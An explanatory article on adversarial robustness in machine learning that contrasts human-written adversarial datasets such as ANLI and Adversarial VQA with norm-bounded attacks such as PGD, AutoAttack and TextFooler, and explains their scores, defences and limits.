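# Adversarial Datasets as Robustness Benchmarks in Language and Vision: What They Measure and How They Differ from Norm-Bounded Attacks

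## Two kinds of adversarial test

An adversarial test in machine learning measures how a model performs on inputs designed to make it fail. Researchers use the term for two procedures that have little in common in practice. In a norm-bounded attack, an algorithm takes an input the model handles correctly and searches for the most damaging change within a fixed size limit, measured by a mathematical norm. A human-adversarial dataset contains new examples that people wrote or chose because a model got them wrong and other people could answer them. Papers report both as evidence about a model's "robustness", but that word covers several properties, and a model can have one without the others.

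### High scores and shortcuts

A trained model is a program that developers fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. These examples, called the training set, are inputs paired with labels, the answers that people consider correct. Developers then run the model on a test set of inputs not used in training and report its accuracy, the share it gets right. They usually make the two sets by splitting one collection at random, so the test inputs share the quirks of the training inputs.

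Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used a toy problem to show that good results on test data resembling the training data can hide a rule that fails elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the layout, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing about their shape. They call such a rule a shortcut. They also cite a real system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the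 scan, and its predictions relied largely on each hospital's pneumonia rate.

The best-documented shortcut in language comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built SNLI, a set of 570,152 such pairs, by showing crowd workers a photo caption and asking for one new sentence of each type. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it. The three labels are equally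 common, so blind guessing scores about 33%. The labels are sound. Bowman and colleagues had four more people judge about a tenth of the pairs, and in 98% of cases at least three of the five judgments agreed, counting the original label.

A model should need both the premise and the hypothesis to do this task. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test set right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, where the same baseline scores about 35%.

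The clues came from the workers' habits. People add a negation to contradict a caption quickly, and they add a purpose to write something that is merely possible. For a caption about a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock, the neutral sentence says she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction says she is not taking money for them. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts. They suspect that the dog example in the instructions helped cause some of them, since it includes generic words like "animals" and a purpose clause.

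They then split the test set into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The overall score therefore overstated the model's ability, though 72.7% is still far above chance. The hard items may still contain clues to the label. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a clue for the other two labels.

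Newer models also have this problem. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) compared samples of SNLI's easy and hard items. They found considerably lower accuracy on the hard ones, both for RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for inference, and for GPT-4o, which judged the hypotheses against pictures generated from the premises. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top cues for contradiction that a hypothesis-only model picks up from SNLI. Such cues remain when language models replace the crowd workers, and *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on the machine-written data.

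More careful collection may help. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two models based on Google's Gemma scored only 21 to 29% without the premise, below the 33.3% that the paper takes as chance. This suggests that these two models found no usable clues in the hypotheses, though some may still exist.

### Three more tasks and their scores

The other tasks that matter for adversarial testing need more than a choice among three labels, and their scores need some explanation.

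In extractive question answering, a model receives a passage and a question and must mark the stretch of the passage that answers it. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, built the standard dataset, with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity"; the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity". They score answers in two ways, and both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the reference answers that people gave. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, recall $R$ is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced, and

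$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the model answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match scores this 0. For F1, "the" is ignored, and two of the model's four remaining words are in the reference. Precision is therefore 0.5, recall is 1, and F1 is about 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts, and the final score is the average over questions. When Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one person's answers as predictions and the others' as references, the person scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the shortfall came from disagreement about where an answer begins and ends.

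In visual question answering, the model answers questions about a photograph instead of a passage, and it answers in its own words. Typical questions are "How many slices of pizza are there?" and "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?" In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected ten human answers to each question. A model's answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it, two thirds if two did, and one third if one did. More than one answer can therefore get credit, as when some people say "white" and others "off-white".

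Dialogue safety is the task of deciding whether a message in a conversation is safe or offensive. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) told their workers to count a message as offensive if it would be out of place in "a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". A list of swear words would miss many such messages. Calling people "snakes hiding in the grass" is offensive even though none of the words are, and some replies are offensive only because of the message before them.

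Accuracy is a poor score for this task because most messages are harmless. In the single-message test data of Dinan and colleagues, nine in ten are safe, so a program that labels every message safe is 90% accurate without catching any offensive ones. They therefore report F1 for the offensive class, on which that program scores zero. The formula is the one above, applied to messages instead of words. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are offensive, and recall is the share of offensive messages that the model flags.

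### One photograph, two tests

*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) includes a photograph of two cats and a television that can illustrate both kinds of test. When asked "How many cats are in the image?", three different models correctly answered 2.

Someone who wanted to break this with a norm-bounded attack would leave the question alone and alter the photograph. Write $x$ for the original image, as a list of pixel values, and $x'$ for the altered one. The rule of the attack is

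$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

which means that no pixel value may move by more than the budget $\epsilon$. Within that limit an algorithm looks for the combination of tiny shifts that does the most harm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with a photograph of a panda. Their $\epsilon$ was .007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet then classified the panda as a gibbon, while to a person the picture looked exactly as before.

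The second test leaves every pixel unchanged. A person looks at the same photograph of the cats and tries questions on a working model until it gets one wrong. The question that entered the dataset was "What brand is the tv?", and the correct answer is LG. Of the three models that had counted the cats correctly, one answered Sony and two answered Samsung, although the question had been written to fool a fourth model. Agrawal and colleagues had already asked their writers to "stump this smart robot", but the robot was imaginary, so nobody could tell whether a question had worked. The later dataset used a real model in the loop, meaning a model that writers see and try to fool while they write.

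Each test assumes that something stays fixed, and its result is only as reliable as that assumption. The pixel attack assumes that the label stays fixed. A picture of two cats still shows two cats after the change, so nobody has to answer the question again. This assumption is usually safe for images and small budgets, but much less so for text, where, as Dinan and colleagues point out, even a small edit can change what a sentence means. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey by Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), cites work in which a significant portion of automatically altered texts did not keep their labels, so a model that changes its answer on such a text may well be right.

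The label does not carry over to the written question, where the right answer changed from "2" to "LG". People must still be able to answer, however. *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), on quiz-like question answering, sets the same condition, and so does *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), whose platform collects examples that a model will misclassify but another person will not. No formula guarantees this, so other people have to check. Sheng and colleagues had at least two people judge each question and accepted it only if the image was both necessary and sufficient to answer it. "What is the capital of USA?" fails because it needs no image. The check seems to have worked, since people scored 91.18% on the adversarial test questions and 80.78% on those of VQA v2, the ordinary dataset for the task.

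Papers differ on whether both kinds of input count as "adversarial examples". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines the term as a small, well-crafted change to a natural input, much as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer to define it more broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. They place small changes at one end of a scale, where the attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that nobody can detect. Further along, the change may be obvious as long as the content survives, as when someone crops a pirated boxing match to get it past a copyright filter. Beyond that, the attacker may create a new input, provided that it looks genuine or contains the required content. At the far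 end, the attacker may use any input.

A norm-bounded attack is at the strict end of this scale, and a question written from scratch is well towards the other end. Many looser perturbation tests fall in between. They alter existing inputs by rule and keep the original label, for example by adding a distracting sentence to a passage.

### Three meanings of "robust"

When a paper calls a model robust, the thing to establish is which of three properties its test measured.

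One kind of test measures stability under small changes. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still gets right under the worst change the attack can find within its budget. (Wang and colleagues use the term more loosely, for accuracy on any test data whose distribution differs from that of the training data.) Robust accuracy is precise, but it covers only inputs very close to ones that someone already had.

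A second property is accuracy under distribution shift, where the test data differ from the training data. The X-ray system failed this way on scans from new hospitals, with no adversary involved. An attacker can also cause a shift on purpose, as *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) notes, so this property overlaps with the others.

Measuring it takes some care. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, imagine one model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 75% on shifted data and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, yet the shift costs it far more. Their remedy is to work out how well ordinary models of a given standard accuracy do on the shifted data, and to credit a model only with what it achieves beyond that. They call the surplus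 effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are the accuracies of model $f$ on the standard and shifted test sets, and $\beta$ is the trend among ordinary models. Across 204 image classifiers, all from 2020 or earlier, they found that robustness to artificial changes, including pixel attacks, often gave little or no robustness to shifts between real collections of photographs.

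The third is being hard for a determined person to fool. Kiela and colleagues argue that this worst case matters more than the average one when a system deals with people in critical settings. Accuracy on the finished dataset is an awkward measure of it. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had people write hypotheses to fool a version of BERT, a language model, that scored 91.3% on SNLI. The same model scored 0.0% on the resulting test set, where blind guessing would score 33%, because the set contained only examples it had got wrong.

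The validated error rate is more informative. It is the share of written examples that fooled the model and whose label other people confirmed. For this model it was 18.33%. The rate depends on the writers as much as on the model. Nie and colleagues treat a lower rate as a sign of a better model only on the assumption that the writers are equally good and the source texts equally hard.

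## How norm-bounded attacks work, and what replaces the norm in text

A norm-bounded attack generates examples by solving an optimisation problem, so the result depends on how well an algorithm solves that problem, not on the skill of human writers.

### The worst change within a budget

Developers train a classifier by reducing its loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$. The attacker leaves the model $f$ alone and looks for the change $\delta$ to the input $x$ that makes the loss as large as possible:

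$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y).$$

The norm, $\lVert \delta \rVert_p$, defines the size of a change. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, as in the panda attack, the budget limits each pixel value separately. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, so the allowed images form a box around the original. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so a large change to one value leaves less for the others. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, three per pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move one value by half the full range, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 of the 255 steps each. Researchers call the set of allowed inputs a ball, whatever its shape.

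A linear scorer shows how such small changes can add up. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01. To turn a cat into a dog, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each move lowers the score by $\epsilon |w_i|$, and together they lower it by

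$$\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 = \frac{8}{255} \times 3072 \times 0.01 \approx 0.96.$$

This flips any item whose margin, the distance of its score from zero, is smaller than 0.96. A cat with a score of 0.6 drops to −0.36 and becomes a dog. A cat with a score of 1.2 drops to 0.24 and stays a cat, and no other change in the box could push it lower. (The damage is a little smaller if some pixels are already fully black or white and cannot move further.)

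Random noise of the same size does far less. If all the weights are equally large, moving each value up or down by 8/255 at random typically shifts the score by only about 0.017, because most of the changes cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an attack's effect on the score grows with the number of inputs, even though the largest change to any one pixel stays the same. They attacked a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With a budget of 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

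They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since much of their behaviour is close to linear. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption behind this part of their argument. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and altered it until an ordinary network was over 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in roughly 20. If the images a network classifies as cats vary in nearly every direction, every photograph of a dog has one close by. Across 18 networks, those with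 fewer such directions had higher robust accuracy, though this correlation does not prove the cause.

### Searching with gradients

For a linear scorer, the attacker can read the worst change from the weights. For a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Because the gradient only describes how the loss behaves near the original image, one large step can miss the worst point.

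Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For the $\ell_\infty$ box it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point inside the box around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
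4. Put any value that has left the box back on its edge, and keep all values within the range of a valid image. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check whether the model gets the result wrong.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\right)\right).$$

If a pixel has a value of 100 and the budget is 8, any value from 92 to 108 is allowed. Suppose the attack starts at 97 with steps of 2, and the gradient is positive throughout. The value goes to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108, where it stays. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the whole change whenever its length exceeds the budget.

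The loss can have many separate peaks inside the box, and PGD may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks were far apart but almost equally high. They conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not find much higher peaks, and that a model that withstands PGD would therefore withstand all such attacks. Their evidence came from a few networks, and later defences showed its limits.

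### Training against the attack

The same attack can serve as a training method. Perturbation training, which most papers call adversarial training, looks for model parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss low even after the attacker has done its worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Developers attack each batch of training images with PGD, keep the original labels, and update the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. They have to generate new attacks each time because the update changes the model.

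Mądry and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. They used a budget of 8/255 and seven attack steps in training. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Network size mattered a great deal, since small networks trained this way could give every image the same label, even though they learned the task well when trained on unaltered images.

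Training against a weak attack can produce a model that resists only that attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with the one-step method at 8/255 classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.00% under a stronger attack.

The method also requires much more computation than ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that for an ordinary step. The resulting models do worse on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published perturbation-trained models with ordinarily trained ones with identical architectures. The perturbation-trained models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a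 collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### What a robust accuracy figure promises

Salvatore and colleagues define robust accuracy as the fraction of test images for which no allowed change produces an error. Taken literally, this is a very strong claim, because it covers every point in the ball. Around a single CIFAR-10 image, with a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings, which makes roughly $10^{3780}$ different 8-bit images, far too many to test.

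Researchers measure how often an attack fails. An attack that succeeds on an image has found an input the model gets wrong, but one that fails may have missed an input that a stronger attack would find. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. In *Catastrophic Overfitting*, a model trained with the paper's own method scores 51.31% under a 50-step PGD attack, and the same model scores 42.43% under a stronger set of attacks.

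Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain why PGD can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. One reason is its fixed step size. Another is that cross-entropy has almost no gradient when the model is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the probability of the winning class so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the model looks robust, an effect called gradient masking. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing its scores by a constant made the attack much more effective.

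Their remedy for the confidence problem is a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. Let $z_y$ be the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ the highest and third-highest scores. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and the loss turns positive once another class scores higher. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the factor cancels. The attack starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, returning each time to the best point found so far.

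AutoAttack, their standard test, combines four attacks. Two are versions of this improved PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with a form of the new loss that aims at particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the test on over 50 models from 35 papers. Their version that takes slightly more computation gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and for 13 models it was more than 10 points lower.

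AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack that was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Strong attacks can also miss different cases. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared two attacks that may alter only a limited number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, one broke 455 cases that the other missed, but missed 263 that the other broke.

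Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. Certification is easy for the linear scorer, since a margin above 0.96 proves that nothing in the box can flip the answer. For a deep network, one approach is to compute, layer by layer, an interval for each internal unit that contains every value the unit could take for any image in the box. The image is certified if the lower end of the correct class's score interval is above the upper end of every other class's. The intervals tend to widen with each layer, so the method fails to certify many images that are safe.

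Randomised smoothing avoids these intervals by changing the classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves the top class with a probability of at least $p$ (more than one half), then no change of $\ell_2$ length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, this limit is about 0.58. Because $p$ is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

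The true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure and the attacked one. The gap was wide in 2020, when Croce and Hein judged that certified defences could not yet compete with perturbation training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. A certificate can also be wrong if the program that computes it has a bug, and Talluri cites work that found bugs in three established verification tools.

### The leading scores

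RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack and accepts results from stronger attacks, including adaptive ones designed against a particular defence. The table lists the leading entries when Bunzel examined the leaderboard in July 2026. Its last column gives the best accuracy on unaltered images of any model, with or without perturbation training.

| Test set and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best accuracy of any model |
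|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All four use *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after perturbation training. It blocks small variations of an internal feature around that feature's average, so small changes in the input have less effect on the network. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so stronger ones may exist elsewhere.

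On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under attack rose from 45.8% in 2017 to about 75%. To estimate how much higher it could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and extrapolated the trend. The trend levelled off near 90%, and they estimated that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

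Part of the remaining gap comes from attacked images whose labels are no longer valid. Their best model scored 73.71%, misclassifying 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify those 2,629 images. For 727 images, too few of the four recognised the original class for the label to count as valid. Some of these 727 had no clear subject, and in 39% of them most of the people made the same mistake as the model. An attack on a robust model can apparently succeed by adding a faint deer to an image of a horse. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.49%.

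This study was small, and three of its four raters had helped build the model. It still weakens the assumption that a pixel attack always preserves an image's correct label. At 8/255, against a strong model, the assumption is false for about 7% of the test set.

### Attacks on text

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in a pixel's value. A word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, and changing a single letter can reverse a sentence's meaning by turning "not" into "now". Researchers have tried three substitutes for the norm, but none guarantees that the meaning stays the same.

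The simplest replacement for the norm in text is a limit on the number of character edits. Attacks such as DeepWordBug swap, drop or insert letters within that limit. Readers can usually still understand the misspelled words, but the model may no longer recognise them. These edits are easy to count, though a spelling checker undoes many of them.

Other attacks replace whole words. The best known is TextFooler (Jin et al., 2020), which ranks the words in a text by how much deleting each one lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. Starting with the top-ranked word, it looks up likely synonyms, discards any that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to an automatic similarity score, and tries the rest. If one of them changes the model's prediction, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that most lowers confidence in the correct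 label and moves on to the next word. The attack needs the model's confidence scores but not its gradients.

If every word has a fixed list of substitutes, the allowed sentences form a finite set. A 12-word sentence with four substitutes per word has $5^{12}$ versions, about 244 million, but interval bounds can cover them all at once, as they do for images. The resulting certificate holds for every sentence the lists allow, but it doesn't show that the substitutes are real synonyms. For example, a thesaurus gives "managing" for "running", which works in a sentence about running a shop but not in one about two dogs running in a field.

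The closest text equivalent of the image attack perturbs embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. An attacker can run PGD within a ball around each word's embedding, but most points in the ball correspond to no word, so nobody could type the result. Replacing such a point with the nearest real word can change the meaning, since words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings. These perturbations are more useful in training, for example in VILLA, a method for models that combine images and text.

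Papers on these attacks usually report a success rate: of the inputs that the model originally got right, the share for which the attack changed the answer. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, argue that this overstates success, because it counts sentences whose correct label has changed too. They also expect a real system to screen out suspicious inputs. In their version, an altered input $x'$ counts only if three conditions hold together:

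$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}\left[\,f(x') \ne y(x),\;\; y(x') = y(x),\;\; D(x') = \text{real}\,\right].$$

Here $C$ is the set of inputs the model classified correctly before the attack, $y$ gives the true label and $D$ is a detector that sorts inputs into real ones and attacks. The attack must make the model wrong, leave the true label unchanged and get past the detector. A detector could catch every attack by rejecting everything, so the paper also reports how often its detector rejects real inputs, which was 6.61% of the time on MultiNLI and 0.83% on AG News, a dataset of news items sorted by topic.

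They ran five attacks on 19 fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters, using 100 examples from each dataset. Against GPT2-XL on MultiNLI, TextFooler's success rate fell from 94.9% to 6%, partly because Gupta and colleagues had trained the detector on TextFooler's own output and partly because the attack did not try to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the detector would probably do better. Gilmer and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner broke many detectors of adversarial images by taking the detector into account.

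The rate of changed labels is more informative about the attacks themselves. On MultiNLI, three of the five attacks changed the correct label in about 40% of cases on average, and a fourth, BAE, did so more often. On AG News, the rates ranged from 11% to 32%. The difference makes sense because changing one word can turn an entailment into a neutral pair but seldom turns a sports report into business news. GPT-4 supplied these labels, and Gupta and colleagues put its error rate at 10 to 20%, so the exact figures are uncertain. However, labelling mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a rate of 40%.

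Their measure also does not test whether a sentence still sounds natural, so "Two dogs are managing through a field" would pass if its label were still correct. Gupta and colleagues expect success rates to fall further if the altered text must also be a true paraphrase of the original. The obvious safeguard is to have people check the text, as was done for AdvGLUE, a benchmark of attacked sentences.

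### Critics and defenders of the norm ball

A valid norm-bounded attack may have little to do with what real attackers do. Gilmer and colleagues make this case against research that presents small changes as a security problem, arguing that its rules come from an abstract game unrelated to any specific security concern. They ask anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to name at least one realistic situation where those rules apply.

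It is hard to find a realistic attack in which the attacker must stay close to an existing input. One candidate that Gilmer and colleagues consider is an attacker who hides a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement, so that the device unlocks a door. The sound has to seem innocent only if someone is in the room, and that person would notice anyway if the assistant confirmed the command aloud. Even then, the advertisement only has to sound like an advertisement, not like a particular earlier recording, so a norm ball around an existing recording is the wrong limit. Gilmer and colleagues leave room for work on small changes with other aims, such as understanding how models generalise.

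Mądry and colleagues had made the main argument for the other side a year earlier. A defence against every change in a precisely defined set guarantees protection from any attack within that set, including new ones, which a defence against known attacks does not. They used the $\ell_\infty$ ball as such a set, though they accepted that it was a rough measure of visual similarity and called for better ones. Robustness inside the ball is also a minimum requirement, because an attacker with more freedom can still make the same small changes. RobustBench adds that norm-bounded robustness has proved useful outside security, for example in transfer learning, where developers adapt a trained model to a new task.

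However, a high score inside one norm ball is weak evidence of robustness to other changes. Talluri cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging kind for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

Robust models can also disagree with people about images that were not made by slightly changing another image. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led a pair of perturbation-trained ImageNet classifiers to different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, largely because of the design. On every picture, exactly one of the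 two classifiers agrees with any given person, so the average has to be 50%. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

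## How people write examples that fool a model

A person trying to fool a model can write anything that fits the task, whereas an attack algorithm searches a fixed set of altered inputs. But the person has to find out what works by trial and error, and other people then have to confirm the label. Nie and colleagues designed Adversarial NLI (ANLI) with both needs in mind and published figures for most steps of the process.

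### From a passage to a test item

Nie and colleagues hired writers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. One job ran as follows:

1. The writer received a short passage, which served as the premise, and a target label: entailment, contradiction or neutral.
2. The writer composed a hypothesis that fitted the target label but that the model might get wrong.
3. The model returned a probability for each label. If its top choice matched the target, the writer tried again, up to 5 times in round 1 and 10 times in later rounds.
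4. If the model chose another label, the writer explained why it might have failed, and the job ended.
5. Two other people checked the pair. If both agreed with the writer, it counted as a verified error. If they disagreed with each other, a third person broke the tie.

One passage from round 1 describes Kota Ramakrishna Karanth, an Indian lawyer and politician whose younger brother was a novelist. The target label was neutral, and the writer's hypothesis was that Karanth had a brother who was both a novelist and a politician. Neutral is correct because the brother may or may not have gone into politics. The model chose entailment, as did one of the first two verifiers, so a third had to confirm the writer's label.

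The development and test sets contain only verified errors. The training set also includes unchecked hypotheses that the model labelled correctly, and pairs for which two verifiers agreed on a different label from the writer's. Nie and colleagues discarded pairs on which the verifiers did not agree. Their totals imply that verified errors make up only about 6% of the 162,865 training items, so most of ANLI's training data consists of failed attempts to fool a model.

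After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the old and new data together. The next group of jobs used this model and a new set of passages.

### Three rounds

In round 1, writers tried to fool a large version of BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The passages came from Wikipedia and had 250 to 600 characters, so they gave writers more material than SNLI's photo captions. Round 2 used RoBERTa, a stronger model, whose training data also included the round 1 examples and FEVER, a dataset of factual claims paired with evidence. For round 3, Nie and colleagues added the round 2 examples to the training data and took passages from news, fiction, transcripts of court cases and presidential debates, and how-to guides, as well as Wikipedia.

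In the table, the apparent error rate is the share of examples where the model's label differed from the writer's target. The validated error rate includes only the errors that other people confirmed.

| Round | Model in the loop | Apparent error rate | Validated error rate | Mean tries | Mean seconds per verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 | 355 |
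| 3, all passages | RoBERTa, more training data | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 | 284 |
| 3, Wikipedia only | RoBERTa, more training data | 14.79% | 6.92% | 7.4 | 337 |

The models became harder to fool. The higher limit on tries may explain some of the increase in tries between rounds 1 and 2. But the limit was the same in rounds 2 and 3, and the mean number of tries on Wikipedia passages still rose from 6.4 to 7.4.

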